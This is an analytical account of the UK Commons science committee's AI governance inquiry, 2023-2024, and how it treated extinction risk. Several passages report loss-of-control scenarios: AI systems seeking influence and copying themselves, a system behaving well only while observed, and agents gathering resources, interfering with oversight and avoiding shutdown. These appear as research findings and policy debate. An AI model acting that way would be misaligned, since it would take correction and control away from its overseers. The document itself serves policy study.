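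In February she described the idea to Hall and Shadbolt as ten commandments for AI, starting with "thou shalt not kill". Hall liked it and thought Britain could lead the world in working it out. Shadbolt compared it to medical ethics, where people had to invent ideas such as brain death and informed consent. He also warned against trying to imagine every use of AI in advance. Neither explained how to build a commandment into a system whose workings nobody can read, or how an inspector could check that it was there.

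### Who the committee invited

The committee heard 24 witnesses in twelve panels before it wrote its interim report. In the first two hearings, members raised human extinction with two of the four panels, the Oxford researchers and the three companies. They came close with a third in January, when Metcalfe asked Patel and Katherine Holden, of the trade association techUK, about a future in which "the machine takes over and we are all consigned to slavery". He did not expect it, but he wanted to know what regulation would prevent it. Holden thought existing regulators needed more capacity and better co-ordination. Patel thought that tools that only make predictions were fairly low-risk, but that AI closer to human intelligence needed stricter rules once it was in use. Cohen had made a similar distinction earlier that morning.

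The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee did not call any of the other eight panels to talk about extinction. The hearing on 8 March was about medicine and drug discovery. The hearing on 29 March was about schools, and FE News' *Teachers and education leaders to be questioned on ChatGPT and AI use* listed cheating, plagiarism and quicker marking among the topics. The 10 May hearing covered music, acting and copyright, and its witnesses included the general secretary of the actors' union Equity. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, and a specialist in law appeared at the 24 May hearing on policing and facial recognition.

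This was a reasonable list for an inquiry into the governance of AI as a whole, but a poor one for judging the risk of extinction. Cohen seems to have been the only witness who specialised in superhuman AI, and the committee invited no researcher who had studied his argument and rejected it. Nobody came from OpenAI or DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. Questions about ChatGPT went to Milward, who reminded members that OpenAI was a separate company and ran its own tests.

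### Vallance's advice

On 3 May 2023, the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee questioned Sir Patrick Vallance about his five years as the Government's chief scientific adviser, a job he had just left. The hearing was not part of the AI inquiry, but the committee used some of it to ask him about AI. Geoffrey Hinton had left Google a few days before, and some of the newspapers were, as Tracey Crouch put it, full of "end of days" stuff.

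Vallance said the large models had surprised everyone, including people very close to the field. When Fletcher asked what the committee ought to examine, Vallance named three concerns for society. The first was how people would tell what was true. The second was jobs, where he thought the effect could be as big as that of the industrial revolution. The third was what would happen when AI systems began to do things that nobody had expected. He thought this might be a longer-term question. He said people disagreed about how far it could go, and that it would be important to understand why and "what assumptions they are making".

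This was the most useful advice anyone gave the committee on the subject that spring. Cohen had published the assumptions behind his argument, and members could have asked a sceptical researcher which of them were false. The two remaining hearings before the summer were on copyright and facial recognition.

Vallance took no side on extinction. When Crouch asked him what he would tell a worried public, he began with the benefits, such as better medical imaging, and then called truth the most immediate problem. The Independent's *AI could affect jobs as much as the industrial revolution* led with employment, although the same newspaper had led with extinction in January.

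On policy he was closer to the companies than to Cohen. He would regulate the application of the technology but not its advance, and he thought too many rules about what goes into AI systems would probably stifle innovation. When Graham Stringer suggested that a pause in development would be wrong because China would carry on, Vallance agreed that "unilaterally falling behind" did not seem sensible. This was an objection to one country pausing by itself and did not address whether the danger is real. Vallance also said that no country could protect itself on its own and that there had to be an international position.

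He disagreed with Hall and Joseph about building a British language model, which he thought unlikely to rival what the big companies had already built. He preferred to put the effort into developing the ability to probe other people's models for weaknesses, though he added that he might be wrong.

### The written evidence

Most of the discussion of extinction took place in the committee room, but a few people had raised extreme risks in writing. CLTR's *Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI) inquiry* summarises a submission that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote as head of AI policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank. The submission presented Britain as well placed to lead the world in understanding and managing extreme risks from AI. It recommended that the Government surround its regulators with experts who could spot gaps between them. It also recommended that the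 Government consider rules that cut across sectors and anticipate dangers, especially as AI became more capable, and work with other countries on shared risks.

"Extreme" is broader than "existential" and can include disasters that people survive, so a reader could accept all three recommendations without believing that AI might kill everyone. The recommendations still conflict with what the companies wanted, because Milward, Gennai and Joseph all supported regulation that responds to particular uses in particular sectors, and a rule that anticipates a danger has to come before the harmful use.

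Other organisations answered the questions the committee had asked. BCS (2022), the professional body for computing, sent in its evidence on the day of the deadline and based it on what it had already told ministers about their plans for regulation. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the City, did write about AI that makes decisions by itself. It worried that firms would no longer know who owned and was responsible for a decision, a concern the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee quoted in its final report.

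### Where they disagreed

Neither Vallance nor any witness at the first two hearings argued at length that AI could not cause human extinction. Metcalfe, who used the word "unrealistic", was a member of the committee, not a witness. Gennai's reply to Fletcher came closest to a rebuttal, but it was fewer than 200 words long. The other witnesses did not necessarily agree with Cohen. People rarely prepare a refutation of something they consider remote, and the committee had invited most of these witnesses to talk about something else.

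Gennai and Joseph expected people to keep control of the AI systems they built, while Cohen expected a sufficiently capable system to escape that control. Members might have narrowed the disagreement by asking Gennai how Google would detect a system that behaved well only while under observation, and by asking Cohen whether any system had ever behaved that way.

The disagreement about timing was milder than it looked, since Vallance's "slightly longer-term" is compatible with Cohen's range of five to sixty years. A long wait is a reason to do other things first if there will be time to prepare later, but it is not evidence that the event is improbable.

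Hall, Shadbolt and several of the MPs differed from the Oxford researchers mainly over priorities. Butler made the sharpest case for addressing present harms. When Hall said that nobody could clean all the bias out of NHS data before using AI, because the work would never end, Butler answered that bias in medicine was already causing a disproportionate number of deaths. She could have accepted every step of Cohen's argument and still wanted Parliament to deal with those deaths first, since people know they are happening and have some idea how to prevent them. Evidence of present harms helps a committee decide how to spend its time, but it cannot show that the probability of extinction is low.

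## The interim report's twelfth challenge, August 2023

Greg Clark's committee published its interim report on 31 August 2023, nine weeks before the Government's AI summit at Bletchley Park. In the fourth chapter, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee set out twelve challenges for anyone who governs AI:

1. Bias: AI can create or prolong prejudices that society rejects.
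2. Privacy: AI can identify people and use information about them in ways the public does not want.
3. Misrepresentation: people can use AI to fake what someone has said or done.
4. Access to data: few organisations hold the very large datasets that the most powerful AI needs.
5. Access to compute: few organisations have enough computing power to develop powerful AI.
6. Black box: some AI systems cannot explain their results.
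7. Open source: publishing code may help innovation, while keeping it private may make harms easier to regulate.
8. Intellectual property and copyright: some AI systems use other people's work, and those people need rights they can enforce.
9. Liability: if someone uses AI to do harm, the law must settle whether its developer or provider is responsible.
10. Employment: AI will disrupt jobs, and governments must prepare for this.
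11. International coordination: AI is a global technology, so countries need to develop the rules together.
12. Existential: "Some people think that AI is a major threat to human life", and if that is possible, governance needs to protect national security.

The committee discussed the Existential challenge in paragraphs 82 to 87. In paragraph 88 it asked the Government to address all twelve.

### "Some people think"

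In the first eleven headings, the committee described in its own voice what AI does, needs or might do, writing for instance that AI "will disrupt" jobs. In the twelfth, it reported an opinion that some people hold, and it left open whether they are right with the words "if that is a possibility". It revised the wording of the twelfth heading in 2024.

The Liability challenge also begins with "if", but there the word only identifies the cases a rule would cover. In the Existential challenge, the committee used "if" instead of making a judgement. The condition is also very easy to meet, because the risk only has to be possible. In paragraph 87 the committee quoted the White Paper's description of existential risks as "high impact but low probability", so ministers had already accepted that they were possible. On the committee's own wording, governance therefore "needs" to provide protection.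 The committee did not raise the harder question of how much protection a small chance of extinction would justify.

The phrase "a major threat to human life" is also ambiguous, because it could describe either a catastrophic or an existential risk. Only the word "existential" in the title suggests the second meaning.

The same confusion appears in paragraph 82. The committee quoted Ian Hogarth on extinction and then introduced Matt Clifford as saying that "such a prospect" would soon be realistic, although Clifford's own words excluded extinction.

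### From extinction to national security

National security policy, which protects a state and its people from hostile countries, terrorists and other attackers, suits the dangers in paragraph 83. The committee took these from the written evidence of Jess Whittlestone and Richard Moulange, who suggested that AI might help people develop new biological or chemical weapons, cause a conflict to escalate by accident, or undermine nuclear deterrence.

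Deterrence depends on each side believing that the other could strike back after an attack. If AI helped one country find another's hidden missiles, the second country might fear losing them and feel pressure to fire first. Automated systems on both sides could also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other faster than their commanders could intervene. In all these cases a government can take familiar steps, such as negotiating with a rival or inspecting a laboratory. The harm could also be enormous, so it was reasonable to connect AI's threat to human life with national security.

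Clark seems to have understood the danger this way. He told the PA news agency, in an interview The Independent reported, that if AI could develop new medicines, it could also develop toxins.

Loss of control fits less well. No enemy would direct the system that Michael Cohen described to MPs in January. A respectable company in a friendly country might build it with good intentions, and intelligence officers looking for hostile plans would find none. Hogarth's quotation includes the phrase "beyond our control", but the rest of the section does not return to the idea.

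It could have done so and still used the language of security. Lord Sedwill, a former National Security Adviser, had testified in June 2023 to a House of Lords committee studying weapons. In paragraph 84, the MPs used two of his remarks, both about armed forces. He did not expect AI to change military doctrine as much as nuclear weapons had, and he wanted Britain to be at the forefront of AI in defence.

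At the same hearing, recorded in the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023), Sedwill had also named "maintaining control" as the central hazard of autonomous systems. He referred to the three laws of robotics from a 1942 short story by Isaac Asimov, under which a robot may not harm people, must obey orders unless they would cause such harm, and may protect itself only if that breaks neither of the other laws. Sedwill wanted auditable proof that an artificial general intelligence contained something similar before anyone let it out of the laboratory. He wanted "complete confidence", though he admitted that he was well outside his expertise.

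Hugh Durrant-Whyte, a researcher in Sydney who had worked on AI for 40 years, explained to the peers why this would be difficult. A self-driving car can meet endlessly varied situations, so no amount of testing can guarantee that its software will always work. Researchers hoped to prove mathematically that a program would do one thing and nothing else, but he did not expect them to succeed soon. The exchange is more relevant to the Existential challenge than the remarks the MPs chose, because it deals with how anyone could know that a very capable system would stay under control.

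### Where the nine people's words came from

The committee said it had based the twelve challenges on evidence it had taken. All nine footnotes to the Bias challenge cite its own hearings and submissions, but only three of the thirteen footnotes to the Existential challenge do. Five cite the press: the *Financial Times*, *The Times*, Vox and, twice, *MIT Technology Review*. The others cite Sedwill's hearing, Government publications and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction.

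The section names nine people:

| Person | Position in 2023 | Kind of source | What the committee used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Osborne | Professor at Oxford | Oral evidence to the inquiry | Nuclear rules as a template for AI |
| Michael Cohen | Doctoral student at Oxford | Oral evidence to the inquiry | The button on Mars |
| Jess Whittlestone | Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Written evidence, with Moulange | Weapons, escalation and deterrence |
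| Richard Moulange | Researcher at Cambridge | Written evidence, with Whittlestone | Weapons, escalation and deterrence |
| Lord Sedwill | Former National Security Adviser | Oral evidence to a Lords committee | AI and military doctrine |
| Ian Hogarth | Chair of the Government's AI taskforce | Newspaper article | "God-like AI" |
| Matt Clifford | Government adviser | Newspaper report | Threats within two years |
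| Joelle Pineau | Vice-president of AI research at Meta | Magazine newsletter | The cost of focusing on general intelligence |
| Will Douglas Heaven | Editor at *MIT Technology Review* | Magazine newsletter | The likeness to bad science fiction |

The four people in the table who gave evidence to the inquiry had all warned of extreme dangers. The two sceptics, Pineau and Heaven, did not give evidence, so MPs could not ask them for their reasons.

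Their quoted remarks contain few reasons. Pineau complained that talk of artificial general intelligence left no room for rational discussion of other outcomes, which could be true even if the danger were real. Heaven suggested that if something sounds like bad science fiction, "maybe it is". This is a sensible warning against gullibility, but it does not show which step in an argument is wrong. Stephen Metcalfe, the member most sceptical of Cohen, had told witnesses in February that "sci-fi becomes sci-fact", according to UK Parliament's transcript, though he was thinking of technology that people could already see a way to build.

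The committee relied on outside material in other sections too. Only two of the six footnotes for the Open-Source challenge cite the committee's own evidence. Public debate about extinction had also grown since its last hearing of the summer, and a report that ignored newspaper coverage would have looked out of date. But the choice of sources affected this section more than most, because it reduced the case against the danger to two short quotations. It also limited what the committee could learn about Hogarth and Clifford. Hogarth had published his article in April, two months before the Government announced his appointment, and members could not question Clifford until he appeared before them in November.

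The committee had already cited a transcript that included a better-qualified sceptic, Durrant-Whyte. When a peer asked about an arms race in AI, he answered first and said that AI was "hugely overhyped". He considered it applied statistics, made more powerful by larger computers and more data. The MPs quoted Sedwill, who answered the same question next. Durrant-Whyte was not talking specifically about extinction, and knowing what a system is made of is not enough to establish what it can do, but he gave a reason for his doubts that other researchers could examine.

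### What the committee left out

In this section, the committee quoted only Cohen's image of the button on Mars. It left out his argument about reward, which explains why AI might resemble such a button. Readers could see that Cohen thought AI might be deadly but had no way to judge whether he was right.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee also quoted Cohen's analogy but left out the policy he recommended in his next sentence. According to the committee's transcript, he said that countries could agree on regulation that "targets the dangerous designs of AI". He thought that safer algorithms would still provide extraordinary economic value. The committee instead cited Vox for the view that an inspection system like those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons would be a serious diplomatic and technical challenge.

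This omission mattered later in the report. In paragraph 122 the committee said it was "unconvinced" that a pause in developing certain types of AI could be made to work. Cohen's rules for long-term planning systems were not a pause. They might also be impossible to enforce, but that would need a separate argument, which the committee did not make.

The committee slightly changed Osborne's evidence. It wrote that he believed the predictions of May 2023 "could come to pass", although he had testified in January, before the predictions were made. It also dropped his "perhaps" and wrote that the nuclear framework "offered a template". Osborne had said this depended on governments first agreeing about the danger.

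The discussion does not mention Jen Gennai of Google. The committee quoted her elsewhere in the report, on the history of AI and on regulation by principles, but left out her argument that people keep control of AI because they set its objectives. Printing that argument beside Cohen's account of reward would have shown readers what the disagreement was about.

The committee also left out useful parts of the written evidence. It used the frightening scenarios from Whittlestone and Moulange's submission, which CLTR summarised, but not the recommendation to consider rules that anticipate extreme risks. Five researchers, three of whom worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, also sent a submission. The committee cited it on the nature of foundation models and on Britain's role in diplomacy, but not in the section on existential risk.

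The committee could have explained Cohen's mechanism and Gennai's reply in one or two sentences within its six paragraphs on the Existential challenge, even though an interim report has to be selective and the committee promised another one.

### Paragraph 16

An early conclusion in the report is hard to reconcile with the Existential challenge. In paragraph 16, the committee warned people against thinking of AI as magic, or as a way of making sentient machines that can improve themselves and take "independent decisions". It said AI was "akin to other technologies" and that people instruct a system and use its output to help with their work.

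If this is true of all AI, including future AI, then AI cannot escape human control, and the danger comes entirely from people who misuse or mishandle it. That might explain why the committee turned from extinction to national security, although it never connected the two passages. The committee's reasoning resembles Gennai's, but paragraph 16 has no footnote.

A more generous reading is that the committee was describing the AI of 2023. Most of the evidence just before paragraph 16 supports this, including Osborne's remarks on the limits of ChatGPT. Mihaela van der Schaar, a professor at Cambridge, had contrasted board games, which have fixed rules, with the NHS, where the data is messy and conditions change unpredictably. The committee also noted that chatbots give false answers and sometimes reveal private data. It had let ChatGPT write the report's opening paragraph, and said in the next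 that AI was "not yet a perfect substitute" for existing ways of working.

These are good reasons to doubt that a chatbot was about to take over the world in 2023. They are little help in judging later systems, and the committee had also heard from Osborne and Patrick Vallance that progress kept surprising experts. A conclusion about existing products alone would have been compatible with the Existential challenge, but the committee did not limit its conclusion this way.

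The comparison with other technologies also conflicts with the first answer given to the inquiry. When Clark asked him to define AI, Osborne replied that adaptiveness and autonomy "distinguish it from previous technologies", and approved of the Government's definition for including them. By autonomy he meant that a system can take actions on people's behalf. Such a system makes at least some decisions by itself, even if a person chose its goal.

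In paragraph 16 the committee rejected a more fanciful claim than the one it had heard. Cohen's argument does not depend on sentience. His agent would need to plan well, but it would not need to have experiences, just as a chess program can beat its opponent without feeling anything. He also did not list self-improvement among his six assumptions.

### What the committee asked for

The committee wanted the Government to explain how it would address each of the twelve challenges at home and abroad. Its main request was a "tightly-focussed AI Bill" in the session beginning in November 2023. That session would be the last chance to legislate before the general election, and the committee thought a new law was otherwise unlikely before late 2025. By then the European Union's AI Act might have become the standard that everyone else followed. Rishi Sunak had told another group of MPs in July that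 the Government could probably do much of the early work without legislation.

At a minimum, the bill would require existing regulators to have "due regard" to the White Paper's principles. This duty might well help with bias in recruitment or errors in medical software, where a regulator already has some responsibility. It would do much less about superhuman AI, because a laboratory developing a general-purpose system might not fall under any regulator, and a duty to consider safety would not alone give anyone the power to stop the work. The committee partly recognised this problem. It asked ministers to check whether regulators needed new powers, and suggested that the twelve challenges might require stronger central coordination.

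The committee's requests for the summit fitted the Existential challenge better. It wanted ministers to invite as many countries as possible, to develop a "shared international understanding" of AI's challenges. That phrase is close to Cohen's language, and his argument about the button depends on rival countries taking part.

The committee also proposed a separate forum in which liberal democracies would protect one another against "enemies of these values". Such a forum would suit the danger of weapons. It could also help with loss of control over AI if the members used it to set rules for their own companies, but the committee described only protection against hostile actors.

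Neither proposal went as far as the nuclear comparison in paragraph 85. Sunak had said in July that an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, was a long way off. The committee quoted him later in the report without saying whether it agreed.

### How readers received it

Some headlines focused on extinction. Sumability's news aggregator page, *Artificial intelligence*, highlighted the "existential threat" and reported that MPs wanted regulation to focus on the danger to human life, although the committee had asked for action on all twelve challenges and had not made this one the focus. Cozier (2023), in *UK Committee calls for international cooperation to address existential challenge of AI*, also put it in the headline, but her article named the challenge only once, in a list.

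PoliticsHome described the threat as one "in the long-run", though the committee had given no date and Clifford's warning concerned the next two years. Digital Health's *AI governance challenges and UK approach analysed in govt report* reprinted the committee's wording, which moved from human life to national security, but included none of the paragraphs that might have explained the move.

Specialists could take quite a different message from the same report. IPKat's *UK Science, Innovation and Technology Committee Report on AI* (2023), written by a copyright specialist who had given evidence to the inquiry, began its account of the findings with paragraph 16, where the committee described AI as an ordinary tool. The headlines described a committee alarmed about human survival, and both accounts had a basis in the text.

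In the press release, which WiredGov carried as *AI offers significant opportunities but twelve governance challenges must be addressed*, Clark spoke of risks to rights "ranging from personal privacy to national security" but did not mention extinction.

Clark denied that the last place on the list meant the committee cared least about extinction. He told reporters that no single risk was a priority and that they "all have to be addressed together", according to The Independent. The report supports him. Employment came tenth, although Vallance had compared AI's effect on jobs to the industrial revolution. The Existential challenge follows International Coordination, and the committee introduced it as "related but separate", so the committee probably grouped them by subject. The Existential challenge also received six paragraphs, as many as Privacy and more than any of the other ten. The words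 "some people think" are better evidence of the members' doubts than its position, because the committee used no such phrase about the other eleven challenges.

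## Government replies and hearings, November 2023 to February 2024

On 25 October 2023, eight weeks after the interim report, the Government published its fullest account of how people might lose control of AI. Officials wrote this account, one part of a three-part report, for the coming summit at Bletchley Park rather than for the committee. Another part covered generative AI up to 2025 and drew partly on intelligence assessments. The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) looked further ahead in the third. Rishi Sunak promised to address people's fears about AI "head on", according to the UK government's *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*.

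### The October discussion paper

The UK government's *Frontier AI* deals with general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day. Eight outside experts commented on it, including Yoshua Bengio, who feared catastrophic loss of control, and Arvind Narayanan, a well-known critic of exaggerated claims about AI. Officials stressed that it was a discussion paper, not government policy, and said they had concentrated on the evidence for risks.

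Officials described two routes to loss of control. In one, people hand over more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems are cheaper than human judgement or at least as effective. Organisations do this even when a system has known faults. Officials cited medical software that had misdiagnosed patients and recommendation algorithms that had steered people towards extremist material. As the economy comes to depend on such systems, taking decisions back becomes more expensive, and removing a system that nobody fully understands becomes risky. Society may then drift in a direction that harms its long-term interests, although no developer intended it. Officials compared this to climate change, which many people can see happening and still find hard to stop.

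Stephen Metcalfe had asked in January why people could not pull the plug. In this gradual scenario they still could, but doing so might also shut down hospitals and banks. Officials did not explain how such a gradual change would kill everyone. The scenario fits better with humanity permanently losing its say over its future.

On the other route, AI systems actively seek influence. A system would need both a disposition to reduce human control and the ability to do so despite countermeasures. The disposition might come from a malicious user who told the system to preserve itself, or from a goal its developers had not intended, since many goals are easier to achieve if nobody can interfere. This argument is broader than Cohen's because it does not require the system to pursue reward.

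To judge whether AI systems could escape human control, officials looked at their ability to manipulate people, hack and copy themselves. In one online study, 1,500 people wrote about a topic with help from a language model that favoured one side, and afterwards agreed with the model's opinion considerably more often. Other researchers had found that larger models told more persuasive lies in simple games of deception. But no system could yet survive and copy itself across the internet unaided, and programs given long tasks often got stuck in loops. Officials concluded that existing abilities were too weak to pose a significant risk of loss of control. They added that losing control would be catastrophic only if AI systems also gained some control over things like weapons or finance.

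Those limits were good evidence that extinction was unlikely in 2023, but much weaker evidence about the risk from later models, because officials also expected rapid progress for several years and could not predict which abilities would appear.

The UK government reported that experts disagreed about the probability. Many thought it "very low", and many were concerned that losing control of AI was "a real possibility" and could be permanent. Officials cited only one source for the first view, an opinion article by two critics that urged people to focus on AI's real harms instead of "End-of-Humanity Hype". One such article cannot show what many experts believe. For the second view, officials cited Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, which gives no probability. They called the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed" and recommended more research whatever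 its likelihood.

GO-Science, which had consulted more than 50 experts between April and September, addressed extinction more directly. It found too little evidence to rule out an existential threat from future AI systems, though it noted that many experts thought such a threat highly unlikely.

This position was more cautious than the White Paper's. In March ministers had themselves described the probability as low, but by October officials attributed that judgement to some experts and reported that others disagreed.

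### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023. One discussion was about loss of control over frontier AI, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs' summaries* (2023). Matt Clifford, who had helped organise the summit as the Prime Minister's representative, described the results to MPs the following week.

All 28 countries present, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley declaration, a joint statement on what frontier AI is, its risks and how governments might work together on them. It covered catastrophic risks, such as a terrorist using AI to build a biological weapon, as well as social harms. It created no formal obligations.

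The countries also agreed to produce a report on the state of the science before the next summit, in South Korea, with Bengio as chair. Clifford compared it, with some hesitation, to the IPCC, the international panel that assesses research on climate change. The report could have helped with the committee's question, because experts from 28 countries would establish what they agreed on. Under its terms, however, the expert panel would not produce new research or recommend policies.

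In a separate agreement with a smaller group of governments, nine AI companies said they would let governments test their next models for the most extreme risks before release. Clifford said the companies could not do this alone because they lacked the secret knowledge needed to test for the worst biological and cyber threats, and because competition would press them to release models early. OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and he doubted that it would feel able to wait as long again. China did not take part. Clifford said that ministers had always meant the agreement for like-minded countries, and that Chinese companies did not serve Western customers anyway.

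The new AI Safety Institute would do Britain's share of the testing. It grew out of the taskforce that Ian Hogarth had led since the summer, and the Government gave it £100 million for that financial year and the next. Emran Mian, the senior official for digital technology, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that companies should not be "marking their own homework". He also argued that public money was useful because the science of testing AI was still new.

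The arrangement had limits. Clifford acknowledged that the companies could "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". The institute had not asked for the models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone would need to run a full copy. It planned to test each model in the form the public would use. This makes sense if the worry is that a terrorist will question a chatbot, but it is less suited to loss of control, since a powerful system might cause trouble inside the laboratory before its release.

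### Clifford and Mian before the committee, 8 November

Clifford appeared before the committee two days before he left his post. Eight members attended, and the questions, including the chair's remarks, were numbered 653 to 755. Nobody asked him about his remark that AI might soon "kill many humans", which the committee had quoted two months earlier, and he did not bring it up.

Clifford came closest to discussing extinction when Aaron Bell asked what China's absence from the testing agreement meant for the world. Clifford said the Government's view was that "today the risk, from today's models, is relatively low". He was talking about people who might use AI for a large cyber-attack or to plan a biological attack from start to finish, and he called it an open question whether the models could help with either. His earlier warning was about models expected within two years, so the two statements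 are compatible, and he did not estimate the chance of extinction in either.

Clifford also repeated a rumour that GPT-4 had cost about $60 million to train, and he expected the models of 2024 to have 10 to 100 times that investment. He said that more investment reliably produced more capable systems, but that not even their makers could predict what a particular system would be able to do. An official who accepts this can still call present models fairly safe after testing them, but would find it much harder to justify the same rating for models that do not exist yet.

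When Greg Clark asked for a definition of safety, Clifford mentioned the "more catastrophic risks" of giving AI systems control of more and more of society and the economy. The discussion paper published two weeks before had described this gradual route. Clark asked whether biased algorithms counted as a safety problem, and Clifford said they did. Clark did not ask how giving AI systems more control might end in catastrophe. Later Clifford told him that the summit had concentrated "in particular on catastrophic risk", and that countries still disagreed about how far bias and unequal economic effects belonged under safety.

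The word "existential" came up once, when Mian answered Dawn Butler's question about organisations that felt excluded from the summit. He said that reporters had set civil society groups worried about the present against companies worried about existential risks, and that this contrast was "massively oversold". He added that the companies also worked on bias, and that some dangers described as long-term might not be. He said nothing to help the members judge how large the existential risk was.

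Metcalfe asked whether a model might learn from the Government's tests. Clifford said that ChatGPT did not learn from one session to the next, though developers could train a model further on new data. The companies had agreed not to use the institute's questions in future versions. Both men were thinking about keeping useful information from criminals. Cohen feared a system that would behave well only until it could escape control, but nobody asked whether the institute's tests could detect one.

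Tracey Crouch told the witnesses that she, like some members of the public, found some of the evidence about AI's potential harms "quite frightening". She asked whether it was unfair to think Britain was behind other countries on safety and regulation. Mian answered that the UK had taken strong first steps in testing frontier models and that regulators were already acting on everyday harms.

At the end, Metcalfe asked whether AI might become sentient. Clifford thought this extremely unlikely and not very important, because a person killed by a robot would not care whether it was conscious. He defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in an uncertain environment and said some systems were starting to show it. He added that some very intelligent people in the field thought human-level AI was possible within a decade, and he wanted governments to prepare. Clifford thus treated sentience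 and independent action as separate questions, whereas the committee's interim report had dismissed them together.

Most of the session was about legislation. Clark and Crouch complained that the King's Speech, delivered the day before, had not included the AI bill they had asked for, while the White House had just issued detailed instructions to American agencies. Mian said regulators had not shown that they lacked powers. He told Rebecca Long Bailey that the gap had been "on the safety side", which was why the Government was investing in testing. He said existing law covered the familiar harms, and a voluntary agreement covered the most extreme ones. Clifford defended this division, saying that companies building something unusually powerful should face "unusual scrutiny", but small firms that only used their models should not have to bear the cost. That is a reasonable way to share the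 burden, but nobody explained what the Government would do if a company released a model that had failed a test.

### The reply to the interim report

The Government's formal response appeared on 16 November as HC 248, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *First Special Report* (2023). According to *Governance of AI Report*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, ministers agreed with all twelve challenges. They pointed to the summit, the taskforce, the institute and a new central team monitoring AI risks, and said they did not want to rush to legislate before they understood the technology better.

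This agreement meant little for the Existential challenge. The committee had only reported what some people think, so ministers could accept its wording without deciding whether those people were right.

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee wrote to Michelle Donelan, the Secretary of State, on 10 November, two days after the hearing, and she replied on 24 November. The committee published its own letter two hours after the Government's response, and published her reply on 6 December. Nobody had asked Mian about extinction at the hearing, so he had promised to come back to members only about the institute's demonstrations and the powers of the Information Commissioner and the Electoral Commission.

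### Donelan and Munby before the committee, 13 December

Donelan appeared with Sarah Munby, the most senior civil servant in her department. In the part of the hearing about AI (questions 756 to 822), the witnesses and members discussed the missing bill, regulators' skills, computing power, productivity and faked videos in elections, but did not mention extinction or existential risk.

Donelan told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that "no country has a full handle on exactly what the risks are", and used this as a reason to delay legislation. She said the next models would arrive within six months, while a new law usually took about a year and a hasty one might stifle innovation. But if ministers did not yet understand the risks well enough to write a law, they were also poorly placed to rate the worst of them as "low probability", as the White Paper had. Nobody asked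 her to reconcile the two positions, and neither she nor Munby offered any evidence for the rating.

Clark compared AI with the Covid pandemic, from which he drew the lesson that governments should prepare systematically for threats whose source they cannot predict. He applied that lesson to gaps in regulators' powers and asked ministers to publish their analysis of those gaps. Munby said that the work was continuous and that regulators usually found they needed better guidance, not new powers. Neither discussed which regulator would be responsible for a system that escaped human control.

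Graham Stringer reported what members had heard on their visit to the United States in September. He thought most of the people they met were "quite relaxed" about AI, though he was not sure his colleagues agreed. He said academics at Harvard and elsewhere were worried about the small number of libertarians who ran the companies and cared little for democracy, rather than about the technology. Donelan rejected that description of the companies and pointed out that they had volunteered for testing. Stringer's account may help explain the committee's later calm about extinction. It is weak evidence about the risk, because readers cannot tell whether members asked anyone they met about extinction or what reasons those people gave.

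Donelan also said that AI "in general" amplifies existing risks, citing the Government's October papers. That description fits fraud, fake videos and cyber-attacks, which criminals managed before AI, but not the discussion paper's account of a system that seeks influence for itself, which no earlier technology could do.

The institute's own researchers had already tested existing models and shown early results at the summit, including work on how far AI agents could act independently of the people in charge of them. Mian had warned in November that much of this work had not gone through peer review. Donelan invited the committee to see the demonstrations in private in the new year.

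### The consultation response, February 2024

In February 2024 ministers published their response to the consultation on the White Paper. In it, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology said that Britain had been the first country to publish "our assessment of the capabilities and risks presented by advanced AI", citing the October reports. Officials had been more modest in October, when they said that the discussion paper was not government policy. The paper had also left the central question open, so the Government still had no estimate of how likely extinction was.

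Ministers did shift their position on legislation in the response, accepting that AI might eventually need its own law, mainly because of the most capable general-purpose models. Until then they would rely on existing regulators, voluntary commitments and the institute.

Clark welcomed this acknowledgement in the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *AI regulatory gap analysis a welcome first step*. He was also pleased that ministers would analyse the gaps between regulators, as his committee had asked in August. He expected regulators to report on their progress by the end of April. He did not comment on extinction. The announcement repeated the twelve challenges unchanged, and Clark said the final report would consider how well the Government's approach met them.

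## The final report's conclusion, May 2024

The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee published its final report on 28 May 2024 and dealt with the Existential challenge in the last seven paragraphs, 205 to 211. In the interim report, the committee had only described what "some people think". It now gave its own view that existential risk "may not be an immediate concern but it should not be ignored", and that policy and regulation should mainly deal with the here and now. It described its answers to all twelve challenges as provisional.

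### The evidence in paragraphs 205 to 208

In paragraph 205 the committee referred to its interim report and quoted the White Paper's phrase "high impact but low probability". It noted that ministers had held the Bletchley Park summit and set up the AI Safety Institute, which planned to test whether AI systems could copy themselves, deceive people or create more powerful models. In paragraph 207 the committee listed the two routes to loss of control set out in the Government's discussion paper of October 2023.

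Paragraph 208 cited the most important source, the interim edition of the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), a study that countries had commissioned at Bletchley Park with Yoshua Bengio as chair. The Government had published it on 17 May, six days before the members agreed their own report. The committee quoted the study's conclusion that the worst outcomes could include humanity losing control of AI, and that there was "no consensus among experts about how likely these risks are".

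The committee also cited Stuart Russell of Berkeley, a senior adviser on the scientific report, who wanted a treaty requiring developers to build an off-switch into their software. It wrote that he had called for this "in light of" findings that AI agents might gather resources, interfere with oversight and avoid deactivation, because doing so would help them achieve their goals. Russell's remark came from an article in *The Times* in September 2023. The committee took its account of the findings from the scientific report, published eight months later, although the mathematical research behind them was older.

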